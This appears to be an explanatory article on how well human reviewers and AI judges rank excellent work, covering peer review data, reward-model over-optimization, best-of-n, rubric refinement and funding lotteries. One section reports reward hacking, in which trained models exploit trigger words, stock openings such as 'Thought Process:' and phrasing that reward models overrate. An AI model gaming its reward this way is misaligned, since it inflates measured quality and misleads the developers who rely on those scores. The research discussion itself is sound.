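Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' preferences. On new pairs in biology, it matched the scientist's choice 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. They point out that this is better than the 61% agreement between human reviewers. That figure is how often independent conference reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better, calculated from 26,731 submissions, and not how often the scientists in the survey agreed.

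Any sufficiently accurate judge should match people more often than they match each other, so a model that does this isn't necessarily superhuman. Two reviewers can disagree because either one made an error, but a perfect judge disagrees with a reviewer only when the reviewer is wrong. By the formula above, if two reviewers agree 61% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with one of them about 70% of the time. The trained model's results are encouraging, but they cover hypotheses of every quality, and they come from different items and people than the 61% figure. They therefore don't show that the model could rank the best hypotheses better than an expert.

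### Agreement among related models

Some researchers argue that AI judges could make peer review less arbitrary. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *APRES* that AI committees are more consistent than human ones. They had four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, rank papers through many pairwise comparisons and accept the top 25%. They compared decisions between different models and between two runs of the same model. Many of these pairs disagreed less often than the two human committees at NeurIPS did.

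Agreement was strongest within model families, and some pairs of models from different families agreed less than a random baseline. Running one model twice is like asking the same committee to vote again. NeurIPS used different people, so comparing models from different families is closer to its experiment, and the advantage was far less dependable in that comparison. If two models agree no better than chance, their judgments can hardly both track the quality of the papers.

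Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that the rankings were meaningful. Higher-ranked papers were more likely to have been accepted, and spotlights and orals were most common near the top. But this evidence covers the whole range of papers and doesn't establish that the models could order the best ones.

Related models can agree because they make many of the same mistakes, which is also why Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* provides an example from grant review, in which several medium-sized models scored 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. On average, their scores correlated at 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the experts' average scores.

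The models must have shared something that the experts' scores didn't reflect. The experts' scores correlated with one another at about 0.59, so if the models had agreed only because they detected the same merit as the experts, the expected correlation between a model and the experts would be at least √0.34 × √0.59, or 0.45. It was about half that. What the models shared wasn't necessarily an error. An influential analysis of the same applications found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores, and the models may have avoided some of that bias because they didn't see the applicants' personal information.

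Feng and colleagues nevertheless argue that consistency is a good guide to accuracy. Among their 13 judges, those that contradicted themselves less also made fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers (rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9). This is partly a matter of logic, because if a judge gives contradictory verdicts on a pair, at least one of them is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of the close pairs, so at least 12.5% of all its verdicts on close pairs were wrong.

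Consistency, however, doesn't guarantee that a judge is right. The 13 judges ranged from small, weak models to some of the strongest of 2025, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency therefore helps a developer choose between a weak judge and a strong one, but it is little evidence that a consistent judge is right about a particular pair. The result also depends on how consistency is tested. Feng and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, which exposes position bias, whereas simply repeating the question made Qwen 3 8B look excellent. Neither check would reveal a preference for AI-written text, because the judge would favour the same answer in either position.

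## What happens when a model is trained on errors at the top

Training a language model on a noisy score changes the model, making answers like the high-scoring ones more common with each round. If a feature unrelated to quality raises the score, that feature can end up in nearly every answer. A funder, by contrast, uses a noisy score once. If a reviewer overrates a weak proposal, one applicant gains, another loses, and the mistake ends there. Best-of-n is similar, since it leaves the model unchanged.

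### Errors a model can learn

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of training with automatic checkers, which include answer-matching programs, software tests and AI judges. They call an error systematic if it depends on a feature of the answer other than its correctness, such as its format or a keyword.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones. The average reward gap between good and bad answers then shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b, but good answers still earn more on average as long as a + b is less than 1. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when every reward was right. However, a Llama model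 collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

Systematic errors can be much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a trigger word. When the word was "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When the answer had to open with "Certainly", the model stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, the harm depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned.

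Real AI judges have similar weaknesses. Training against a judge that gave credit for stock openings produced a model whose output was just "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Researchers found a subtler case with a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording.

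Low agreement about excellent answers mainly wastes effort, while a small shared bias can change what the model produces. Unrelated personal tastes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but if 55% of annotators choose the longer of two excellent answers on thousands of prompts, they push the model consistently towards length. When the answers are equally good, that may be the only consistent preference in the data.

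The bias can also get worse as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without a reference answer, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A developer who checks the judge only at the start of training could miss this.

### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how real quality changes as optimization gets harder. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used them for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

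gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. (This β is unrelated to the one in the next part.) The formula was fitted with n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise can't produce that fall. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error both follow bell curves and are independent, then

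expected quality above average = R × score above average

where R is the reliability of the score. With R at 0.4, a proposal that scores 20 points above average is on average 8 points better than the pool, and one that scores 40 points above is 16 points better. High scores exaggerate quality, but a higher score still means a better proposal. A fall needs another kind of error, and Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the reward models met outputs unlike those they had learned from. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

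Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among outputs, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra optimization is wasted, or harmful, once K is much larger than the logarithm. More data helps very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

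They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels were wrong, yet the gain still grew roughly as predicted. The labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so the errors fell mostly on pairs that were close in quality, which is the kind of mistake annotators make with two excellent answers. But each error was independent, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a bias that all the annotators share.

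### Which mistakes at the top are expensive

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about errors among excellent outputs. In *Chasing the Tail*, they argue that over-optimization comes mainly from a reward model's inability to tell excellent answers from merely great ones.

Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model. If training finds the best possible solution, it multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to

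e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model move a long way towards high-scoring outputs.

Zhang and colleagues then make two assumptions. Latent quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the starting model's outputs, so an output's quality is simply its rank. The reward has the same even spread, so errors only rearrange the outputs. Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 states that the KL divergence depends on β alone, whatever the errors, and that

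win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here q(u) is the latent quality of outputs that receive reward u. The win rate is the chance that an output from the trained model is better than one from the starting model.

At β = 0.1, about 63% of the weight falls on the tenth of outputs with the highest rewards, and at β = 0.01, nearly all of it does. These settings are close to best-of-9 and best-of-99 in win rate and KL divergence. Errors near the top of the scores matter more than errors near the bottom, and the theorem can also show which errors at the top matter most.

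The table gives results calculated from the theorem for several kinds of error. Its last two columns use value instead of rank. The values follow the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution from the discussion of wrong orders, with an average of 50. The starting model has a win rate of 0.5.

| Error in the reward | Win rate, β = 0.1 | Win rate, β = 0.01 | Average value, β = 0.1 | Average value, β = 0.01 |
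|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.990 | 140 | 443 |
| True top tenth in random order | 0.895 | 0.950 | 122 | 158 |
| True top tenth in reverse order | 0.890 | 0.910 | 107 | 84 |
| Best 1% swapped with worst 1% | 0.806 | 0.364 | 94 | 86 |
| Top tenth correct, all others reversed | 0.642 | 0.990 | 128 | 443 |

Reversing the order of the top tenth of outputs lowers the win rate by only 0.010 at β = 0.1, and by 0.080 at β = 0.01. The loss can't exceed 0.1 however hard the model is trained, because every output in the top tenth is still better than 90% of what the starting model writes. There is mild over-optimization, as the win rate peaks at about 0.925 and then falls towards 0.900. Random order, which is closer to what an unreliable judge would produce, lowers the win rate half as much as reverse order.

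Swapping the best 1% of outputs with the worst 1% affects far fewer outputs but does about eight or nine times as much damage. When β is small enough, the win rate falls almost to zero, because the trained model writes only the very worst outputs.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best outputs correctly. The last row supports this at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, though, more than a third of the weight falls outside the top tenth. At that setting, a reward model that gets only the top tenth right does much worse (0.642) than one that gets only the top tenth wrong (0.890).

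The theorem therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Zhang and colleagues draw. Outputs with high rewards need to be good, and when the penalty is weak, this matters more than anything else. Ranking good outputs correctly matters much less, at least for the win rate. Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, refining rubrics by comparing excellent answers, might still help by keeping bad answers from getting high rewards.

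### If the best outputs are worth far more

Win rate penalizes errors at the top only lightly, because it scores a brilliant proof and a competent one as nearly equal if both beat almost everything else. The losses are larger in the Pareto columns. Reversing the top tenth loses 24% of the average value at β = 0.1 and 81% at β = 0.01, where it does as much damage as swapping the best 1% with the worst. Even random order in the top tenth loses 64%.

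The trained model is still better than the starting model, whose average is 50, but it misses most of the improvement a correct ranking would have brought. The win rate is probably the better guide for everyday questions, where a dozen excellent answers may be equally useful. The Pareto columns may be a better guide for research ideas, if a few ideas are worth many times the rest.

Swapping bad outputs into the top can also do far more harm than these columns show. The worst output in this Pareto distribution is worth 25, half the average, but a fabricated medical dose or a program that deletes the wrong files has negative value.

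Two of the theorem's assumptions limit how far these numbers apply. The first is that outputs of equal quality receive equal rewards, which rules out a preference for long or flattering answers among equally good ones. The second is that rewards are evenly spread, but real judges often bunch their scores near the top.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which studies the course of training in a simplified mathematical model. An error in an output's reward usually does little harm if the reward is still below the average for the model's current outputs, because training will not make that output more common. It also does little harm if the model hardly ever produces the output. The most dangerous error gives a bad output a higher reward than the best output.

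Some reward errors can help training, which a simple distinction between good and bad outputs would miss. Suppose a mediocre output is common, the best output is rare, and both are rewarded accurately. Training can settle on the mediocre output for a very long time, because common outputs have more influence on each update. Giving the mediocre output an unfairly low reward can then speed up progress towards the best one.

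Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the usual accuracy measure for reward models so that it ignored mistakes that were probably harmless. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4. Evidently, knowing which mistakes are harmful in theory is not enough to identify the best reward model.

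### A perfect ranking can be a poor teacher

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring output by any margin, so only the order of the scores matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model can be arbitrarily slow.

The reason is that the standard algorithms push each output up or down according to how far its reward is from the average. If the rewards are 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, the order may be perfect, but the pushes are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

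(variance of the rewards)^(−1/3)

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The variance is calculated over the outputs that the model currently produces, which means that a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a reward model standing in for human judgment. To build a perfectly accurate but slow teacher, they compressed the true rewards without changing their order, which gave them a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 but correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs. The perfectly accurate teacher improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one flawed reward model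 did better than the true rewards.

With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the flawed reward models and sometimes began to fall, so these results don't support choosing inaccurate reward models. A combination of accuracy and variance best predicted early improvement, although that finding comes from only a handful of reward models.

Low variance is likely when an AI judge gives every answer a similar, fairly good score, as the judges in the study of scientific hypotheses did. Some algorithms partly correct for this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers use for reasoning models, compares several answers to the same prompt and calculates

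advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training pushes each answer up or down. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so four answers with scores of 90, 91, 92 and 93 get practically the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 30, 60 and 90. This prevents tiny pushes when the small differences are real, but it also produces full-sized pushes when trivial differences between excellent answers are noise. That matters most if the noise hides a slight preference for one style. Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division.

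### How far best-of-n can go

Best-of-n can't teach a model bad habits, but a larger n searches harder for any output that the reward model overrates. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied this using a measure they call tail calibration, which compares the true quality of the highest-scoring outputs with the average for all outputs. They start from an identity:

average quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

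Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at position u in the reward model's ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) moves towards the top. With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A larger n can therefore make results worse only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

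Whether Q eventually falls as n grows depends on the reward model's errors. If the errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, increasing n keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), an extreme score is more likely to come from a large error than from high quality, and the benefit of selection eventually disappears. If errors are largest for bad outputs, those outputs can fill the top of the ranking and make selection worse than random choice, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

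Gui and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations, then tested real reward models on tasks where a program could check the answers. One data set covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. All six exceptions involved writing code. For one reward model, accuracy on code peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. For three others, even n = 2 was worse than choosing at random, and accuracy eventually fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can also fail in this way.

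In a separate test on mathematics problems, a reward model that saw both question and answer showed no clear drop in accuracy up to n = 256. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 points. The drop disappeared when the researchers hid the question's content but kept the usual conversation format, so the change of format may have mattered more than the lost information.

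Tail calibration also gives developers a way to choose n. Gui and colleagues measured it on half of the data, limited n where it looked poor, and checked the result on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, but by less than 1 point across all 65. Tail calibration predicted where a limit would help (AUC 0.983), but ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well (0.972), and the difference could easily be chance. Average accuracy can in principle hide failures at the top, but it rarely did in these data.

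The reward models in that data set date from 2024 or earlier, and 32 answers per prompt are too few to show failures that appear only at n = 1,000. The tests also counted every answer as either right or wrong, so they can detect a reward model that ranks broken programs above working ones, but not one that ranks a clumsy working program above an elegant one.

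## Whether better measurement can separate the best

Reviewers rank excellent work unreliably because their errors are large compared with the differences between the items. An organizer has reason to try reducing these errors before giving up on the order if the best items may be worth far more than the rest. In the heavy-tailed example above, a reward that put the top tenth of outputs in random order lowered a strongly trained model's average value by 64%, so recovering even part of the order could add a lot of value.

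Some methods make evaluators agree without making them more accurate. Researchers can tell whether accuracy has improved by comparing the result with something outside the process, such as a second panel's scores or a later outcome.

### More reviews

Each independent review adds information, but the Spearman–Brown formula implies that it adds little when single reviews are as noisy as those at ICLR. The 2027 conference had 3.09 first-round reviews per paper, down from 3.90 a year earlier. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that returning to 3.90 would take about 33,000 more reviews. At three hours each, those reviews would take about 50 working years, on top of the 188 that reviewers had already spent.

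In the simulation, the extra reviews raised the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance (those in the top 32% by quality) from 58.5% to 60.8%. The chance of rejecting a paper in the top tenth fell from about 25% to 21%.

A larger improvement would require far more reviewing. With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.19, going from 3.09 to 3.90 reviews per paper raises the reliability of the average from 0.42 to 0.48. That reliability would have to reach about 0.81 for 80% of the accepted papers to belong on the list. This would take around 18 reviews per paper, or 1,100 working years, even if reviewers used a finer rating scale than ICLR's.

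The 33,000 reviews would probably do more good if they all went to papers near the cut-off. In the simulation, 21% of papers had an average rating exactly at the cut-off. Giving those papers all the extra reviews would more than double the number each received.

Extra verdicts from AI judges cost almost nothing, but each one adds less because the judges share so many errors.

### Discussion and rebuttal

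Most funders and conferences let reviewers talk before a final decision. The mock NIH panels described earlier directly test this practice, because four panels drew on the same set of applications. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Scores compared | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels' averages |
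|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Before discussion, the panels' average scores agreed about as well as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for three independent reviewers. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels. Part of the agreement within panels came from the rules, since NIH expects other panel members to score within the range that the assigned reviewers announce.

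Two panels gave the same application the same average score before discussion, 3.0 on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst, but different scores afterward. In one panel, all three reviewers then announced a 4. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed their scores to 5. The other panel ended with an average of 3.0, so at least one panel's final score was wrong.

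The study probably overstates how much discussion increased disagreement between panels. Each panel discussed only the applications in the top half of its preliminary scores, so any application discussed by two panels had already scored well in both. This made the initial gap between panels on these applications artificially small. The average gap rose from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after, but the comparison included only 12 applications.

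Other research suggests that discussion changes few decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions* cites estimates that panel discussion changes the funding decision for only 10–13% of proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites two studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

During rebuttal and discussion at ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other ratings, but lowered only 5% of those more than 2.5 points above.

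Arbuzov and colleagues tested what such changes would do if reviewers learned nothing new. They simulated papers of known quality and gave them first-round ratings as noisy as the real ones. They then replaced each rating with the final rating from a real review that had started at the same score and at a similar distance from its paper's other ratings.

In the 2025 version of this replay, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. About a third of the papers that moved onto the list belonged there, compared with half of those they displaced. The results for 2024 were similar.

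The decline is almost inevitable because the replay picks low ratings at random and raises them towards the others, which discards some of what those reviewers noticed. The replay also leaves out anything that reviewers learned from the rebuttals. A real reviewer might discover that a supposed error in a proof was a misreading, and raising the rating would then improve the selection. Honest changes of mind would also be mostly upward, because authors use rebuttals only to defend their papers.

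The replay produced only about three-fifths of the real increase in agreement. The rest may have come from reviewers accepting the same good argument or following one another. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers raised 27.0% of ratings when authors replied but only 2.7% when they did not. This suggests replies matter, although authors may be more likely to reply when they have a good answer.

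The replay therefore shows that agreement can increase while selection gets worse, but not that rebuttals make selection worse. The two NeurIPS 2021 committees provide better evidence on real rebuttals. The correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion, and it should have risen more if reviewers had learned much about the papers' shared merits. Some authors replied only to the committee that had scored them higher, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Discussion may still catch particular mistakes, but it seems to do little to improve the overall ranking.

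### Rubrics that separate strong answers

An AI developer can also change what a judge looks for. With a rubric, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, so two strong answers often tie. Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure for breaking these ties:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and writes a first rubric.
2. Strong models write a pool of candidate answers.
3. A judge scores the answers with the current rubric and picks the top two.
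4. GPT-4.1 looks for what separates those two answers and adds or rewrites criteria to capture it.
5. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats.

In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the first rubric. GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it. Revising the rubric this way adds information because the strong answers reveal requirements that the first rubric missed.

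Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with different rubrics and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool came from a wider set of strong models.

| Training method | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance | PRBench finance score |
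|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating great answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

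GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to test how well a rubric captures one fixed judge's preferences. But a model could raise its win rate by learning GPT-4.1's preferences, including any bad ones. The benchmark scores are a better test of quality because experts wrote the criteria behind them. Those scores rose by 17% on HealthBench and 12% on PRBench's finance questions, so the model learned more than just GPT-4.1's preferences.

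Comparing the refined rubrics with the first rubric overstates the benefit of refinement itself, because only the refined rubrics drew on answers from stronger models. Training the small model to imitate such answers, without a rubric, gave a win rate of 35.9% on general prompts. The best rubric added less than four points to that win rate, but almost nine points to the win rate on health prompts.

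Refinement also left most of the ranking problem unsolved. For pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen model, the first rubric matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the diverse refined rubric matched it 47.9% of the time. Ties count as wrong in these figures, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a rubric did worse than chance. For pairs from the weaker base model, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

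Even so, win rates and benchmark scores held up much longer during training with the diverse refined rubric than with the first rubric, where they peaked early and then dropped quickly. The refined rubric may have helped mainly by keeping bad answers from getting high rewards.

### Direct comparison

Asking a reviewer which of two items is better removes the effect of differences in how harshly reviewers score. But in the Norwegian grant data, adjusting for harshness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

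If reviewers' errors are as large when they compare two items as when they score them separately, a comparison contains less information than two scores because it doesn't record the margin. In the grant example, if two proposals are 3 points apart, one reviewer would rank the better one first about 61% of the time with either method. Comparison is more accurate only if seeing two items together helps the reviewer notice more. Seeing them together did help the AI judges in the study of scientific hypotheses, but not enough to make them reliable.

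Comparing every pair also takes a lot of work, since ten proposals make 45 pairs. Reviewers can instead rank the items they have already read. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest combining such rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer lists. Two papers with no reviewer in common can still be compared through a chain of papers that share reviewers.

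Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a more radical design for a conference like ICLR 2027. An automatic check removes a fifth of submissions. Authors then rank sets of short summaries of other people's papers, spending about six minutes on each summary, until every remaining paper has 20 judgments. The top 30% of submissions get three full reviews each, and the conference accepts 25%.

This design accepted 76% of the papers in the top quarter by quality, compared with 57% when every paper got three full reviews. It would take about 87 working years, less than half the time ICLR's first round took.

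Most of that gain probably comes from the number of judgments rather than from using comparisons. The simulation assumes that someone sorting summaries judges about as well as someone reading the whole paper, which nobody has tested. If each quick judgment had a reliability of only 0.05, 20 independent ones would have a combined reliability of 0.51, higher than that of three full reviews at ICLR's noise level. But readers of the same summary would not make independent errors. If the summary hides a flaw or oversells a result, all 20 readers may miss it, and their agreement would look like accuracy.

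### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know things about their work that reviewers don't, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. When NeurIPS asked authors in 2021 to estimate the chance that their papers would be accepted, the median answer was about 70%, nearly three times the actual acceptance rate, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues. Asking authors to rank their own papers avoids this problem, since they can't put every paper first.

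The isotonic mechanism uses such rankings to adjust review scores. It finds new scores r that follow the author's order while staying as close as possible to the original scores y:

minimize Σ(yᵢ − rᵢ)², with r never increasing from the author's top paper to the bottom one

Suppose an author's four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author considers the third paper better than the second. The mechanism replaces both the 7 and the 4 with their average, 5.5. The first and last papers keep their scores because those scores already fit the author's order.

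Su and colleagues tested this at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. For each paper, they adjusted one randomly chosen review score and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The main version of the mechanism reduced the squared error by 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the other reviews, so the true percentage reduction is probably larger.

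But part of the improvement does not come from what authors know. Averaging two noisy scores often makes both more accurate, even if a coin toss decides which scores to average. For an author with two papers and reviews as reliable as ICLR's in 2023, a random ranking would cut the measured error by about 11%. The test also compared adjusted scores with single reviews, while a real conference starts from an average of three or four reviews. It measured how well the scores predicted other reviewers' opinions, so it could not detect a bias that reviewers shared.

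Later citations are a more independent test. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* tracked citations to the ICML papers for 16 months. When authors had several accepted papers, the papers they had ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations, and the ones they had ranked lowest averaged 13.8. Ranking the same authors' papers by final review score instead gave averages of 25.6 for the highest and 17.6 for the lowest.

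That advantage over review scores depends on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first although it scored lower than their other submissions. Without that paper, the gap would be about 10 citations for authors' rankings and 11 for review scores. Conferences want reviewers to find such papers, but one success doesn't show that authors can do it regularly.

The evidence from rejected papers is stronger. Authors' favourites among these averaged 12.4 citations and their lowest-ranked papers 6.4, while citations barely differed by review score (10.0 against 9.2). The pattern remained when the researchers excluded self-citations. Authors' rankings therefore seem to add information, especially where reviewers have stopped making careful distinctions.

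Authors' rankings are of limited use for comparing the very best papers, though, because authors rank only their own work. Authors had ranked three of the six papers that won ICML's top award in 2023, and in each case an author had put the winner first. The rankings supported the committee's choices but could not have shown which of the three was best. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes using the method to help select award winners.

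Even authors don't know precisely how their own papers rank. When co-authors at NeurIPS 2021 ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time.

Authors may also answer differently once their rankings affect decisions. Su and colleagues had promised that the rankings would not affect decisions, and 59.4% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if they did. A professor might rank a student's paper higher because the student needs a job, for example. The mathematical guarantee that honesty is the best strategy holds only under conditions that exclude such motives.

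Su and colleagues therefore recommend using rankings to direct attention rather than to make decisions. If an author's ranking clearly conflicts with the review scores, the conference could assign extra reviewers to that paper, so that scarce reviews go where they are more likely to correct a mistake. For its 2026 conference, ICML adopted a policy of asking authors for rankings and computing adjusted scores once the first reviews were in.

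### Checking the outcome

Evaluators can sometimes check a fact instead of making a fine judgment. A proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid, a test can show whether a program works on given inputs, and a replication can provide evidence that an experimental effect is real. These checks add information that more opinions may never supply. For example, Lindner and Nakamura point to famous papers whose effects nobody can reproduce, a problem that neither high scores nor many citations would reveal.

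A check can change the result a great deal. The AI-generated research ideas, for example, lost their lead once researchers carried them out. But those projects took an average of 103 hours each, compared with perhaps three for a review. An organizer would have time for such checks only on a shortlist, where they would also be most useful.

Checking for errors settles only some disputes between evaluators. At NeurIPS 2021, the chairs planned to accept a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. Of the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed, the chairs rejected four because of such a flaw, including one that a committee had chosen for a spotlight. The committees disagreed about whether the flaws in two others were fatal, and the chairs accepted those papers on condition that the authors made changes. Many of the other disputed papers were borderline.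 In some cases the committees disagreed about how valuable the contribution was, which a proof checker cannot settle.

A check can separate excellent items only if some of them fail it. Two valid proofs of different theorems both pass a check for validity, even if one opens up a new field and the other is soon forgotten. Developers can compare programs on more facts by adding harder tests or measuring speed and memory use. For a research proposal, the deciding fact may be whether the experiment works, and the funder has to choose before anyone knows.

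## Choosing at random among the best

A panel that cannot reliably rank the best proposals could draw lots among them. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that NIH do this. Under their "modified lottery", reviewers would only decide which applications were meritorious, and a computer would draw the winners from that pool. If NIH had money for 10% of applications, the pool might contain the top 20 to 30%. Losing applications would go into the next draw four months later, so applicants wouldn't have to rewrite them. Each researcher could enter one application per draw, and new investigators could have a separate draw with better odds.

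Fang and Casadevall called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". But NIH's scores weakly predict later citations, so a draw discards some information and could lower quality, which it would not do if the existing system were literally a lottery.

In the running example, a three-reviewer panel that funds the top 10% of proposals by score gets an average quality of 59.1, in a pool that averages 50. Drawing the same number of winners at random from the top 20% gives 57.2, and drawing them from the top 30% gives 56.0, so the funder loses 20% or 34% of the gain from funding the top 10%. On a bell curve, these percentages are the same however noisy the reviewers are, but selection by noisier reviewers adds less quality, so the funder loses fewer points. If the average of three reviews had a reliability of only 0.2, as Forscher and colleagues estimated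 for NIH proposals, drawing from the top 20% would lower average quality by 1.0 point instead of 1.8.

### Two kinds of draw

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the two rules that funders use. The more common rule is to set a quality threshold and draw the winners at random from the proposals above it. New Zealand's Health Research Council adopted it in 2013, and the British Academy and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have since done the same.

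The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates each proposal's quality and puts an interval around the estimate to show its uncertainty. If there is money for k proposals, the funding line is the k-th highest estimate. The foundation funds all proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line and rejects those whose intervals lie entirely below it. It picks the remaining winners at random from the proposals whose intervals contain the line.

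Suppose six proposals compete for three grants. The table shows each proposal's chance of funding if the funder takes the top three, if it draws from all proposals with an estimate above 55, and if it uses the Swiss rule.

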